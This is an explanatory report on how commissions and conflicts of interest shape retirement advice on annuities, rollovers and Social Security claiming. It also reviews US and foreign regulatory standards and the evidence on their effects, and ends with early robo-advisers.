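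In February 2015, President Obama announced a rule that would have made brokers put retirement clients' interests first. The Department of Labor issued it in April 2016, and a court struck it down in 2018. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, sales of the most expensive quarter of variable annuities fell by 52%, while sales of the cheapest quarter fell by 9%. Most of that drop came before the final rule existed, but firms were already preparing for it. In a Deloitte survey published in March 2016, 78% of brokerages and similar firms had begun planning or making changes.

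The industry objected to the study. Sheryl Moore, who runs a market research firm that tracks annuities, responded to the first version. Moore (2020), in *Flawed Study Captures the Variable Annuity Industry’s Attention*, made several points:

- Filings list the highest commission an insurer might pay, and brokerages keep a share of it. Moore knew of no variable annuity that paid more than 8%.
- Banks, independent brokers and insurers' own employees sell in different ways and earn different amounts, so comparing their commissions is misleading.
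- Sales of every type of annuity fell because the rule forced insurers to overhaul their systems, which distracted them from selling.
- Many fee-only advisers turn away clients with less than $250,000, so people with modest savings would lose access to advice if commissions disappeared.

The first objection weakens the exact figures more than the overall finding. If the filed rates are a noisy measure of actual pay, the noise would usually make the link between commissions and sales look weaker than it is. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the error could bias the estimate in either direction, but they got similar results with two other statistical methods for handling it. In the 2021 revision, they also split the sales by type of broker. Insurers' own brokers were more sensitive to clients' costs than independent brokers were, but commissions mattered for both.

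Expensive annuities lost more than half their sales, while cheap ones lost less than a tenth. Distraction could explain a general fall in sales, but it explains this difference poorly. The researchers point out that the market was already moving toward cheaper products, and the rule may only have sped this up. On access, they found no sign that annuities with low minimum purchases lost ground, but they could not observe how wealthy the buyers were.

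### Switching customers into worse contracts

A broker who has already sold someone an annuity can earn a second commission by replacing it. US tax law lets a customer move money from one annuity to another without paying tax, but only the value of the investments moves, so the customer loses any income guarantee built up in the old contract.

For example, suppose a retiree bought a variable annuity before the 2008 crash. Its funds are now worth $100,000, but the contract guarantees withdrawals of 5% a year for life on a base of $140,000, or $7,000 a year. If she exchanges it for a contract that pays 5% on the $100,000, her guaranteed income falls to $5,000 a year. A broker paid a 6% commission earns $6,000 from the exchange, and the original insurer no longer has to honor a costly guarantee.

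Barbu (2021) reports in *Ex-Post Loss Sharing in Consumer Financial Markets* that insurers used exchanges to remove more than $429 billion of older variable annuities in about a decade. About 98% of the exchanges went through brokers, and customers said their main reason for exchanging was their broker's advice. Barbu calculated that by 2011 someone who had bought in 2007 could expect benefits worth at least $1.30 for every dollar invested. Customers gave up the most generous contracts most often.

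The $429 billion is the total value of the contracts, not the amount customers lost, and some of those exchanges may have suited the customer. Barbu estimated the benefits that insurers took from inattentive customers at $1.62 billion in 2018, a figure that depends on a model of how customers choose. Barbu also checked for innocent explanations, such as divorce, a shorter life expectancy or fear that the insurer would fail, but none fit the pattern. Customers who exchanged their contracts were on average poorer and less financially sophisticated than other owners.

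Pay can affect a purchase even when nobody gives advice. In 2016, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed whether firms selling annuities without advice had told customers about enhanced annuities, which pay more to people whose health is likely to shorten their lives. It found no industry-wide failure, but staff at a small number of firms had not explained this properly. A customer with heart disease could therefore have bought a standard annuity and received less every month for life, and the insurer could have profited from the difference. In 2019 the regulator fined Standard Life £30.8 million and Prudential £23.9 million over such sales, and criticized the bonuses that encouraged their call handlers to put selling first.

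### What advisers told people posing as customers

Sales figures combine what brokers recommend with what customers want. To separate the two, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to real US advisers. ideas42, a behavioral research organization that worked on the study, describes 284 visits between April and August 2008 in *Redefining “Suitable” Financial Advice* (2018). The researchers chose at random which of four portfolios each actor would claim to own:

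- **Chasing returns.** The customer had 30% of the portfolio in a sector that had recently done well and wanted more like it. This is usually a bad strategy, but frequent trading earns the adviser fees.
- **Employer's stock.** The customer had 30% in shares of the company they worked for. Moving the money would reduce the customer's risk and also earn the adviser a fee.
- **Low-cost index funds.** The customer already had a cheap, diversified portfolio, and the adviser could earn more only by changing it.
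- **Cash.** The customer had no particular strategy and wanted higher returns.

Advisers helped customers who held too much employer stock, a case where good advice also earned the adviser money. They encouraged customers who were chasing returns to continue, and they tried to move people out of index funds into actively managed funds with higher fees. Only 7.5% of advisers encouraged a low-fee strategy such as index funds, and advisers routinely downplayed the fees.

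Because the portfolios were random, differences between the customers can't explain the pattern. But these were first meetings, and an adviser may agree with a stranger's bad idea to win the business. Reuter and Schoar link this to an Australian experiment by Agnew and colleagues, in which advisers gained trust by giving good advice on an easy topic. Clients were then more likely to follow conflicted advice on a later topic. A retiree might reasonably trust an adviser on a $200,000 annuity because the adviser was right about a household budget, even though the adviser had nothing to gain from getting the budget wrong.

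### Advice on when to claim

When a client delays Social Security, the 1% adviser in the model loses money, and the client has less to spend on what the agent sells. David Blanchett of the asset manager PGIM and Jason Fichtner, a former acting deputy commissioner of the Social Security Administration, looked for signs of this in the 2019 Survey of Consumer Finances, a large US household survey. ThinkAdvisor's *Are Advisors Giving Conflicted Social Security Advice?* (2024) reports that they found households with an adviser claimed Social Security earlier, on average, than households without one.

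NBC New York reports that wealthier households who worked with professionals paid by the hour, such as accountants, tended to claim benefits two years later than those who worked with brokers paid on commission. For the worker in the example, claiming at 64 instead of 62 would raise the monthly benefit from $1,400 to $1,600.

The pattern fits the model, but the survey didn't record what any adviser recommended, and people choose their advisers for reasons that also affect when they claim Social Security. Someone who leaves work at 62 with a large workplace account may look for a broker to invest it, and would have claimed at 62 anyway. A business owner who already has an accountant may plan to work until 68. Households could also have picked a broker because they wanted to keep their savings invested and live on Social Security. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something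 like the audit study's random assignment, in which similar 62-year-olds ask different kinds of advisers the same question.

In an older survey, Greenwald, Biggs and Schneider questioned over 400 advisers in spring 2011 for *Financial Advisors' Role in Influencing Social Security Claiming*. *How Financial Advisors Influence Social Security Claiming* (Greenwald and Schneider, 2012) presents the detailed results, including answers about two imaginary clients aged 62. One was an unmarried woman in excellent health with $700,000 to invest, who hoped to retire as soon as possible. Only 19% of advisers would have suggested that she delay claiming as long as she could, while 52% would have told her to claim when she stopped work and 28% to claim immediately. The other was a married man in average health with $800,000, whose circumstances were close to those of the couple in the example. For him,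 20% would have suggested delaying as long as possible.

Both clients would have had to spend savings that an adviser might otherwise manage, so pay could have influenced those answers. But the advisers also seem to have thought about the decision in a way that favors claiming early. When asked how best to describe delaying benefits to a client, 38% chose a gamble on living longer than average, and only 21% chose insurance against running short of money. More than half rated break-even analysis as an excellent or very good way to decide. Just 24% felt very knowledgeable about spousal benefits. When the researchers asked what would help, 71% were extremely interested in calculators from Social Security for finding the best claiming age, which suggests many advisers wanted to do better.

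### Mistakes that pay doesn't explain

In the model, an adviser who misjudges V can give bad advice even without a conflict of interest. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested for this by looking at how a large group of Canadian advisers invested their own money. The advisers made the same mistakes as their clients, trading too often, buying funds that had recently done well, preferring expensive active funds and diversifying too little. They trailed the market by about 3% a year after costs, much as their clients did.

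Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers who left the industry kept investing as they had before, even though they had no clients left to persuade. This suggests that they had not bought expensive funds mainly to convince clients that the funds were a good idea. A higher w would not have helped with these advisers, because they already recommended what they believed was best.

Mistaken beliefs could also explain part of the audit study, since an adviser who chases returns with their own money would naturally encourage a customer who does the same. The variable annuity results are much harder to explain this way, because believing in active management gives a broker no reason to prefer the version of an annuity that pays a higher commission when both versions hold the same funds. Pay and mistaken beliefs probably both matter, and they may be connected, because a firm that earns its money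 from active funds is likely to hire and train people who believe in them.

The quality of advice also varies between advisers. Reuter and Schoar describe a study by Foerster and colleagues of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and 800,000 clients. The identity of the adviser explained much more about how a client invested than the client's own risk tolerance, income or investment horizon. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk-taking to one at the 75th raised the share of a client's money in risky investments by 20 percentage points. For a retiree with $600,000, that is another $120,000 exposed to a market crash.

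Social Security staff earn no commission when someone claims benefits, yet they have also given poor guidance. A widowed person may qualify for both a survivor benefit and a benefit based on their own work. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Higher Benefits for Dually Entitled Widow(er)s* (2018) explains that an application counts for both unless the applicant restricts it. If the survivor benefit is larger, the widowed person can take it first and let their own benefit grow until age 70.

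Suppose a widow of 67 qualifies for a survivor benefit of $1,900 a month and a retirement benefit of $1,800 on her own record. If she applies for both, she receives $1,900 a month for life. If she applies only for the survivor benefit, she still receives $1,900 now, and at 70 she can switch to her own benefit, which will have grown to $2,232. She would then receive $332 more each month, but she has to know the option exists.

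The inspector general found that the Social Security Administration had often failed to tell widows and widowers that waiting could raise their benefit. InvestmentNews' *Social Security underpaid 82% of dually entitled widows and widowers* reports that auditors picked 50 cases at random from 13,564 people who had become entitled to both survivor and retirement benefits before 70. In 41 of the 50 cases, waiting would have brought a higher benefit. Financial Advisor's *Social Security Underpaying 82% of Widowed Spouses* gives the resulting estimates of 11,123 people affected and $131.8 million in underpayments to the 9,224 who were already 70 or older, or about $14,300 each. The 82% applies only to this group, not to all widowed people, and with a sample of 50 the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

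The problem may have continued. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *SSA Needs to Take Steps to Ensure Widow(er)s Are Appropriately Paid* (April 2026) reported that another audit had found widowed people who may not be receiving their full benefits. One of the two groups the audit covered had become entitled to both benefits in the same month.

The official names for the claiming ages may push people toward a worse choice, even though nobody earns a commission from them. "Full retirement age" sounds like the age at which a worker gets the largest benefit available, but the benefit keeps growing until 70. In *Seniors in the Workforce and Reducing Confusion*, Fichtner (2026) told a Senate committee that the Social Security Administration should rename 62 the "minimum monthly benefit age" and 70 the "maximum monthly benefit age". The House had already passed a bill to do so.

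### When conflicted advice still helps

Whether biased advice harms a retiree depends on what they would have done without it. A broker who recommends an expensive fund harms a retiree who would otherwise have bought a cheap, diversified one, but may help a retiree who would have left everything in a checking account.

Reuter and Schoar describe a study by Chalmers and Reuter (2020) of a retirement plan for Oregon's public universities. Employees could choose among several investment firms, one of which offered meetings with brokers. Chalmers and Reuter used age, salary, education and similar facts to predict which employees would want a broker, then compared those who used one with similar employees who didn't. Those with brokers paid higher fees but took considerably more stock market risk. Their portfolios moved by about half a percentage point more for each 1% move in the market. Many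 of those without brokers had stayed in the plan's default, a money market fund that earns little over a long career.

The plan later limited new members to two investment firms. One had a money market fund as its default, and the other had a target-date fund, which holds a mix of stocks and bonds and shifts toward bonds as retirement approaches. The brokers' portfolios had about the same market risk as target-date funds for people of the same age, but significantly lower returns after fees. Once the plan offered target-date funds, employees no longer needed a broker's help to invest in stocks.

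In *Financial advice and retirement savings*, Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2026) followed more than 20,000 clients of a large Swiss bank from 2011 to 2021. They had records of every meeting and who had asked for it. They focused on cases where the adviser made contact to discuss retirement, since clients who ask for advice may already have decided to save. In an ordinary month, 0.3% of clients without a tax-exempt retirement account opened one. The rate was 7.4 percentage points higher in months when an adviser contacted them.

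The tax savings on these accounts are worth about 2% of a typical Swiss employee's income each year, and clients did not seem to save less elsewhere or borrow more to get them. The bank also gained, because among clients who already had an account, advisers' calls brought significantly more money into retirement funds, which earn the bank commissions and fees, but not into retirement savings accounts, which do not raise its profits. Index funds returned 0.64 percentage points a year more than the retirement funds before tax, but this difference could have been due to chance and was much smaller than the tax benefit.

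These clients were saving for retirement, which adds to the assets a bank can charge for. A retiree who delays Social Security or buys an annuity from another company takes money out of the bank, so the same advisers would have less reason to call about either choice. The advisers were also somewhat more likely to contact men, and especially wealthier and better-educated clients, even though poorer clients were slightly more likely to act on the advice they received.

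## What suitability, best-interest and fiduciary rules demand, and what they changed

In the United States, an adviser's legal duty to a retiree depends on the adviser's license and on what they recommend. An insurance agent, a stockbroker and an investment adviser could all recommend the same annuity to the couple with $600,000, and each would owe them a different duty. Lawmakers and regulators wrote these duties for human advisers and the firms that employ them, and whether they apply to an AI adviser is a separate legal question.

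### The five standards

Suitability, the loosest standard, requires a recommendation to fit the client's circumstances, but not to be the best one available. Until 2020 this was the main duty brokers owed ordinary customers nationwide. A broker who had found several suitable products could recommend the one that paid the highest commission, as Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) explain in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*.

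Brokers now have to meet a best-interest standard under *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees investment markets. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, a broker who recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given its risks, rewards and costs. The broker must disclose fees and conflicts of interest in writing. The firm must limit incentives for its brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's, and it must end sales contests, quotas and bonuses based on sales of particular securities within a limited period.

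The SEC forbids brokers to place their own interest "ahead of" the customer's. *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the brokerage industry's trade association, SIFMA, notes that the SEC did not adopt a stricter phrase from an earlier Labor Department exemption, which told advisers to act "without regard to" their own interest. In the model of advice and pay, an adviser who followed the stricter wording would ignore the difference in pay. The SEC's wording could require only that w be at least 1, meaning that the client's dollar counts at least as much as the broker's. That may not protect the couple choosing an annuity, since an adviser with w at exactly 1 could still keep quiet about a good annuity or sell a bad one. However, the SEC doesn't apply its rule as a formula, and a broker would struggle to show a reasonable basis for selling the bad annuity, though keeping quiet about the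 good one would be easier to defend.

Registered investment advisers, many of whom charge asset-based fees, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under a 1940 federal law. They must act with care and loyalty, and recommend what is best for the client regardless of how much they earn from it. According to an SEC staff bulletin, this duty applies to the entire client relationship, while a broker's best-interest duty applies only to recommendations about securities and accounts. A fiduciary may still have conflicts of interest. For example, the adviser who charges 1% a year loses money if the worker waits until 70 to claim Social Security, but must still give good advice.

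States are the main regulators of insurance agents. State regulators draft common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which added a best-interest standard to its model rule on annuity sales in 2020. Nearly every state has adopted some version of the model, according to the NAIC (2024). Under the model, an agent must not put their own or the insurer's financial interest ahead of the buyer's, but several provisions weaken this duty. New Hampshire's *Suitability in Annuity Transactions* (2024), one state's version, excludes the agent's pay from the definition of a "material conflict of interest". The $12,000 commission on a $200,000 annuity is therefore not a conflict that the agent has to avoid or manage. The NAIC reasoned that agents already describe their pay to customers, and that most customers know agents get paid. Under the New Hampshire rule, though,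 an agent has to estimate the amount only if the customer asks.

The agent also has no duty to consider products outside their license or other strategies available in the market. An agent can comply with the rule without comparing the annuity with delaying Social Security, even though delaying is the better buy for many couples.

Federal pension law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), is the strictest of the five but binds the fewest advisers. It prohibits fiduciaries from taking commissions or any other pay that varies with their advice, and tax law extends the prohibition to individual retirement accounts. Firms can still take such pay if they meet the conditions of an exemption, which the Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026) reprints in full. Among other things, a firm must:

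- give advice in the client's best interest, charge no more than reasonable pay and make no misleading statements;
- acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary;
- write down the specific reasons for recommending a rollover, which means moving savings from an employer's plan into an individual retirement account, and give them to the client before the money moves;
- review its own compliance every year and have a senior executive certify the result;
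- keep its records for six years.

A firm that discovers a violation can avoid a penalty by repaying the client's losses, correcting the error within 90 days and reporting it to the department. A firm that violates the conditions intentionally or systematically can lose the exemption for ten years. But these rules apply only to advisers who count as fiduciaries, and many do not under a test from 1975.

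### What an annuity seller must ask and record

The state annuity rule has the most detailed list of facts to gather. Before recommending an annuity, an agent in New Hampshire must make a reasonable effort to learn at least these 14 things about the buyer:

1. Age
2. Annual income
3. Financial situation and needs, including debts
4. Experience with financial products
5. What they need insurance for
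6. Financial goals
7. What they plan to do with the annuity
8. How long they can leave the money invested
9. Investments, annuities and insurance they already have
10. Liquidity needs, meaning how much cash they may need at short notice
11. Liquid net worth
12. Tolerance for risk, including returns that the insurer does not guarantee
13. Where the money for the annuity will come from
14. Tax status

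The list omits health, though health largely determines how long the payments will last. It also omits a spouse's age and income, and the age at which the buyer plans to claim Social Security. The list is a minimum, and a careful agent would cover these under needs or goals. An agent who only fills in the 14 boxes could sell a life annuity to someone with advanced heart disease without asking about their health.

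At the time of the recommendation or sale, the agent must record in writing what they recommended and why. A customer who refuses to answer the agent's questions must sign a statement that they understand the consequences. Customers who buy an annuity that the agent did not recommend sign a different form. These signatures also protect the agent, because the best-interest duty does not apply when a customer withholds information and the agent makes no recommendation.

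When a sale replaces an existing annuity, the agent must also consider surrender charges, lost benefits, higher fees and whether the customer has made another exchange in the past 60 months. This requirement addresses the exchanges Barbu studied, in which customers gave up valuable guarantees on a broker's advice. The insurer must also review each recommendation before it issues the contract. Under provisions such as the Arizona Legislature's *Duties of insurers and producers; definitions*, brokers and investment advisers can satisfy the state rule by following their own federal standards, but the insurer must still monitor them. Iowa's insurance commissioner said in March 2024 that reviews had found "deficiencies" in this monitoring, according to Hilton's *Regulators near completion of guidance on compliance with annuity rules*.

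Regulation Best Interest has a similar but shorter list of facts, and the SEC requires brokers to keep records of the information they collect from customers and give to them. The rule's text contains no general requirement to write down the reason for each recommendation. Without a written reason, an examiner reviewing a sale three years later has to infer why the broker thought it suited the customer.

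### The same couple under each standard

Suppose $400,000 of the couple's savings is in the worker's 401(k), the most common kind of US workplace plan. They receive three recommendations: that the worker claim Social Security at 62, that they roll the $400,000 over into an account with a 1% yearly fee, and that they spend $200,000 on an annuity that pays the seller a 6% commission.

| Standard | Claim at 62 | Roll over the $400,000 | Buy the annuity |
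|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability (brokers before 2020) | Does not apply to claiming alone | Applies if the advice involves securities; the move must fit the couple | Applies to variable annuities; a cheaper one may exist |
| Regulation Best Interest (brokers) | Does not apply to claiming alone | Applies; the broker must consider the costs | Applies to variable annuities but usually not to fixed ones |
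| Fiduciary duty (registered investment advisers) | Applies if the couple are clients | Applies; the adviser gains $4,000 a year and must deal with that conflict | Applies, including to advice against buying |
| State annuity rule (agents) | Does not apply | Applies only if the money goes into an annuity | Applies to every type; the commission does not count as a conflict |
| Federal pension law | Does not apply | Applies only if the adviser passes the 1975 test | Applies only to money in a plan or retirement account, and only if the adviser passes the test |

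Retirees have the least protection when the advice is about claiming Social Security, although waiting would bring this couple $157,000 more if both lived to 92. Social Security is not a security, an annuity contract or a plan investment, so a broker or agent who only says "claim now" may owe no specific duty under four of the five standards. A broker who told the couple to claim now so that they could leave their portfolio invested might owe one, because a regulator could treat that as advice about an investment strategy. General fraud laws still apply, but they deal with deception and may not cover an adviser who sincerely recommends claiming at 62.

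### The Labor Department's three attempts

The Department of Labor enforces federal pension law. Its 1975 regulation decides who becomes a fiduciary by giving investment advice for pay. People with control over a plan's investments can qualify by another route, but an ordinary adviser must meet all five parts of a test:

1. They advise on the value of securities or other property, or on buying, selling or investing in them.
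2. They do so on a regular basis.
3. They and the client have a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding, written or not.
4. Both understand that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions.
5. The advice is individualized to the particular needs of the plan or client.

Rollover advice often fails on the second part. A worker may meet a broker for the first time at 62 and agree that afternoon to a recommendation to move $400,000. The broker may then manage the money for 20 years, but has given advice only once while it was in the workplace plan. In 2005 the department wrote in an advisory letter that a recommendation to roll over was generally not investment advice, which would mean it failed the first part too.

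The department has tried three times since 2010 to change the definition, according to Groom Law Group (2026), a law firm that advises on benefits. A rule it finished in April 2016 would have treated many one-off recommendations as fiduciary advice, but a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule in March 2018 (NAIC, *Project History*, 2020). Egan, Ge and Tang found that firms had cut sales of the most expensive variable annuities by then.

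In December 2020 the department kept the old test but reinterpreted it. It argued that a rollover could count as the start of regular advice if the adviser expected to keep advising the client afterward. A federal court in Florida rejected this policy on February 13, 2023, and one in Texas threw out the corresponding parts of the 2020 document on July 9, 2025.

Meanwhile, the department published another definition on April 25, 2024. Insurance groups sued, and two Texas courts suspended the rule on July 25 and 26, before it could take effect. The department dropped its appeal, which the appeals court dismissed on November 28, 2025. The Texas courts then entered final judgments against the rule on March 12 and 17, 2026. In a March 20 notice, the Department of Labor restored the 1975 test to the regulations from April 20 and withdrew its whole 2020 explanation of how the test applies to rollovers.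 The exemption's conditions, including written reasons for a rollover, remain in force but bind only firms whose advisers meet the test.

Both sides have a serious argument. Daniel Aronowitz, who heads the department's benefits agency, said that the 2024 rule had wrongly imposed fiduciary status where there was no "relationship of trust and confidence", and that the SEC and the states already regulate brokers and agents. On this view, a salesperson whom a worker has just met is not a trusted adviser, and the worker should know that. On the other side, surveys that Bhattacharya and colleagues cite found that many clients assume all advisers are fiduciaries. Most people also decide on a rollover only once or twice, so a test that requires repeated advice leaves out what may be the largest transaction of a worker's life.

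Groom Law Group expects no new rule under the current administration, and the status of the 2005 letter is unclear. Advisers evidently still find the area difficult, since the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, has issued a new guide to it (Sagalow, 2026, *Beware of fiduciary missteps when making 401(k) rollover recommendations*). Certified planners commit to act as fiduciaries when they give financial advice, so a worker who chooses one is promised loyalty even where pension law doesn't require it.

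### What happened where brokers were fiduciaries

Supporters of a stricter duty expect it to make bad advice more expensive to give, while opponents expect it to add legal and compliance costs, drive firms out of the market and leave the quality of advice unchanged. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) tested both predictions in the version of their study published in *Econometrica*.

Courts in some states had ruled that brokers were fiduciaries under state law, while courts in others had not. The researchers obtained every sale of a deferred annuity by one of the five largest US annuity companies from 2013 to 2015. They kept the 22,472 sales in counties along borders where the brokers' duty changed, on the assumption that people living on either side were otherwise similar. They also had a comparison group, since some advisers were registered both as brokers and as investment advisers and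 owed a federal fiduciary duty in every state. If something else about a state affected annuity sales, it should have affected both groups. The estimate is therefore

effect = (brokers with the duty − brokers without it) − (dual-registered advisers in the same states as the first group − those in the same states as the second)

Where brokers were fiduciaries, the annuities they sold had risk-adjusted returns 0.20 percentage points a year higher. Returns for dual-registered advisers barely differed, and the combined estimate was 0.25 points. On $200,000 earning the average return of 2.8%, an extra 0.25 points would add $500 in the first year and about $11,000 after 15 years. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a difference of about 0.03 to 0.47 points.

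Both groups could sell the same contracts on either side of a border, so the gain came from what they recommended. Brokers with the duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed annuities, which credit a return linked to a stock index and protect the buyer against losses. The variable annuities they sold had more and better-rated investment options. The calculation assumes that buyers use their contracts optimally, which many don't. If 1% of buyers a year cash out early and pay a surrender charge, the estimated gain is still 23 basis points.

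The opponents were right that firms would leave. Counties where brokers were fiduciaries had 16% fewer brokerage firms, or about one fewer for every two counties, since the average border county had about three. The total number of firms, including those registered as investment advisers, was 9% lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Better average advice doesn't by itself prove that the duty changed anyone's recommendations. Suppose three firms sell annuities returning 2%, 3% and 4%, and a new rule adds the same paperwork for each. If the 2% firm was the least profitable and closes, the average return rises, even though the other two firms recommend what they did before. If the 4% firm closes instead, the average falls. Higher fixed costs can remove firms from the market, but they give no firm a reason to start selling a 5% annuity, so they can't produce advice better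 than the best already available.

Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore looked at the very best sales. Returns were more than two percentage points above normal for the border, month and client's age in 0.6% of sales by brokers without the duty and 1.6% of sales by brokers with it. The share did not change for dual-registered advisers. The duty must have discouraged bad advice, because extra paperwork alone could not have raised the brokers' share. The results were less clear when they compared sales by the same firm on both sides of a border. Returns were no higher on the stricter side, although most other features of the firm's annuities were better.

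The researchers then built a model of which firms enter a market and what they recommend, and estimated how much each mechanism contributed. Higher fixed costs explained about 2% of the improvement in advice and almost all of the fall in the number of firms. Local firms' costs rose by far the most. Most firms that faced a penalty for bad advice found it more profitable to improve their advice than to leave the market.

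In simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, but fewer firms remained. Even a version that raised only fixed costs did better than barring the firms with the worst advice, because a ban gives the remaining firms no reason to change. The simulated results depend heavily on the model. The sales data come from one insurer and include only people who bought an annuity, so they can't show what happened to anyone who went without advice.

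### Fewer clients in Canada

In 2001, five of Canada's ten provinces required firms that sold mutual funds to join a new self-regulatory body, the Mutual Fund Dealers Association. Members had to appoint a compliance officer, meet capital requirements of up to C$200,000, file monthly financial reports, learn about their clients and recommend suitable investments. *Investor Protections and Stock Market Participation* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2023) compared these provinces with the other five, using a survey of more than 30,000 households, with and without advisers, from 1999 to early 2004.

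The share of households with an adviser fell by about 3 percentage points, from 35%, and ownership of mutual funds fell by 2.3 points, although regulators had hoped that greater confidence would bring more people into the funds. The average household moved 1.7% of its financial assets out of stocks, putting 1% into cash and the rest into bonds. The new rules did not cover advisers at banks, and use of those advisers hardly changed, so a general loss of interest in advice is unlikely to explain the decline.

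Most people who already had an adviser kept them. The decline came from households without one, who became less likely to sign up, and stock ownership fell most among the less wealthy. The reason seems to be that advisers covered their new costs by looking for richer clients. In records from two fund dealers, the share of new clients with small portfolios (below the previous median) dropped by 21 percentage points after the change. New clients paid a lower percentage fee, down 0.4 points from 2.49% a year, but about C$270 more in total because their accounts were larger.

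How much the others lost is harder to judge. If stocks return five percentage points a year more than cash, a 2.5% fee takes half of the extra return. The same researchers' earlier work on Canadian advisers found that clients trailed the market by about 3% a year. So a household that stayed in cash may have lost less than it appears from the figures. The survey did not measure whether advice improved for those who still received it. The average respondent was 47 and had more years to benefit from stocks than a retiree has.

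The American and Canadian rules raised costs in different ways, which may explain part of the contrast. When a court treats a broker as a fiduciary, bad advice costs the broker more than good advice. Compliance officers and capital requirements cost a firm the same whatever it recommends, and those costs burden small accounts most. If this explanation is right, a rule that penalizes bad recommendations should reduce access to advice less than one that mainly adds procedures. The two studies can't settle this because they cover different products, countries and decades.

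### Commission bans in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia went further and banned many of the payments. The evidence on the effects of these bans is weaker because each applied to the whole country, leaving no similar group of clients for comparison. Linnainmaa and colleagues quote two RAND economists who complained in 2015 that there had been "little rigorous research" on the reforms many countries adopted after the financial crisis.

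At the end of 2012, Britain banned advisers from taking commissions on the retail investments they recommended and required them to charge fees agreed with the client instead. An adviser who charges the same fee whichever product the client picks no longer gains by recommending the expensive one. But the ban left a conflict of interest for advisers who charge a percentage of assets, because they still lose income when a client buys an annuity.

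The main worry about such a ban is that people with modest savings may lose access to advice. If advice costs, say, £1,500 whatever the client owns, the fee is 2.5% of a £60,000 pension pot but only 0.3% of a £500,000 one. People with small pots may decide not to pay, and advisers may look for richer clients, as they seem to have done in Canada. The Financial Conduct Authority has since written rules for "targeted support", which let firms suggest a course of action to groups of customers in similar circumstances without giving full personal advice.

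The British ban on commissions covered only advised sales, so a company that sold an annuity without advice could still earn a commission. Buyers could avoid a visible adviser's fee this way, but they paid for the commission through a lower annuity income.

Australia banned most commissions on new investment advice from July 2013 and required advisers to act in clients' best interests. The ban left existing commissions in place until 2021 and exempted life insurance. Its effect on access to advice is hard to isolate, because any of several later changes could have made advice scarcer on its own. A public inquiry exposed widespread misconduct, the large banks sold or closed most of their advice businesses, and the government introduced exam and degree requirements.

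Firms still had an incentive to sell their own products after the Australian ban. A bank that employs advisers and runs retirement accounts collects yearly fees on every account its advisers open, without paying anyone a commission.

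## What early robo-advisers improved and where conflicts remained

A robo-adviser has no salesperson to pay, so it doesn't need the commissions that Britain and Australia banned. According to *The Emergence of the Robo-advisor* (Fisch, Labouré and Turner, 2018), the first two for ordinary US investors, Wealthfront and Betterment, began giving advice in 2010. Human advisers generally charged 1% to 2% of assets a year, while robo-advisers charged between nothing and 0.5%. At Betterment's 0.25%, the couple with $600,000 would pay $1,500 a year, compared with $6,000 for an adviser who charges 1%.

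A lower asset-based fee also weakens the conflict of interest. If the couple spend $200,000 on an annuity, a firm charging 0.25% loses up to $5,000 over ten years, instead of the $20,000 lost by one charging 1%. In the model of advice and pay, the cheaper firm would recommend an annuity worth $15,000 to the couple if it valued each dollar of benefit to them at just over 33 cents, compared with $1.33 for the 1% adviser. In practice, annuities rarely came up because many robo-advisers only managed portfolios.

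### From questionnaire to portfolio

The software works in five steps, and at each one the firm makes design choices that can affect what it earns.

| Step | What the software does | How the firm's interest can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Asks about goals, time horizon, income, assets and tolerance for losses | The firm can leave out questions whose answers might shrink the account, such as whether the customer has a mortgage to pay off |
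| Risk score | Turns the answers into one of a few risk levels | If some levels earn the firm more, it gains by setting the cutoffs so that more customers land in them |
| Model portfolio | Assigns the mix of funds and cash for that level | The firm can include its own funds, or cash held at its own bank |
| Rebalancing | Sells what has grown beyond its target and buys what has fallen below | Trading venues may pay the firm for sending them orders |
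| Tax trades | Sells investments at a loss to offset taxable gains, then buys similar ones | The firm can promise tax savings that it doesn't deliver |

Suppose a customer has $400,000, and the model portfolio is half stocks and half bonds. If stocks rise 20% and bonds stay flat, the account holds $240,000 in stocks and $200,000 in bonds, so the software sells $20,000 of stocks to buy bonds. After a stock market crash, it sells bonds to buy stocks, when many people would rather sell their stocks.

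To reduce a customer's taxes, the software might sell a fund that cost $50,000 and is now worth $42,000. The $8,000 loss cancels $8,000 of taxable gains elsewhere. Selling at a loss has no such benefit inside a tax-deferred retirement account, where many retirees keep most of their money. US tax law also disallows the loss if the customer buys essentially the same investment within 30 days of the sale.

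Two of the SEC's other robo-adviser cases concerned this last step. In 2018 Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty because it told clients it would watch for those disqualifying purchases but did not. They occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the service. In 2023 Betterment agreed to pay $9 million over misstatements about its tax service, which scanned some accounts less often than the firm had told clients and contained coding errors. Because the same software ran every account, a single mistake affected thousands of clients at once.

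### What changed in clients' portfolios

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a free tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. The software calculated how much of each of their existing stocks clients should hold for a better balance of risk and return, and it could add others from a list of up to 15 that the brokerage chose. Clients could place all the trades with one click.

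People who choose to use such a tool may differ from those who don't, so D'Acunto and colleagues used the brokerage's phone records. On certain days, its human advisers called clients to promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who missed the call, reasoning that clients who missed the call were as likely to benefit as those who answered. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first group includes only people who agreed to try the tool.

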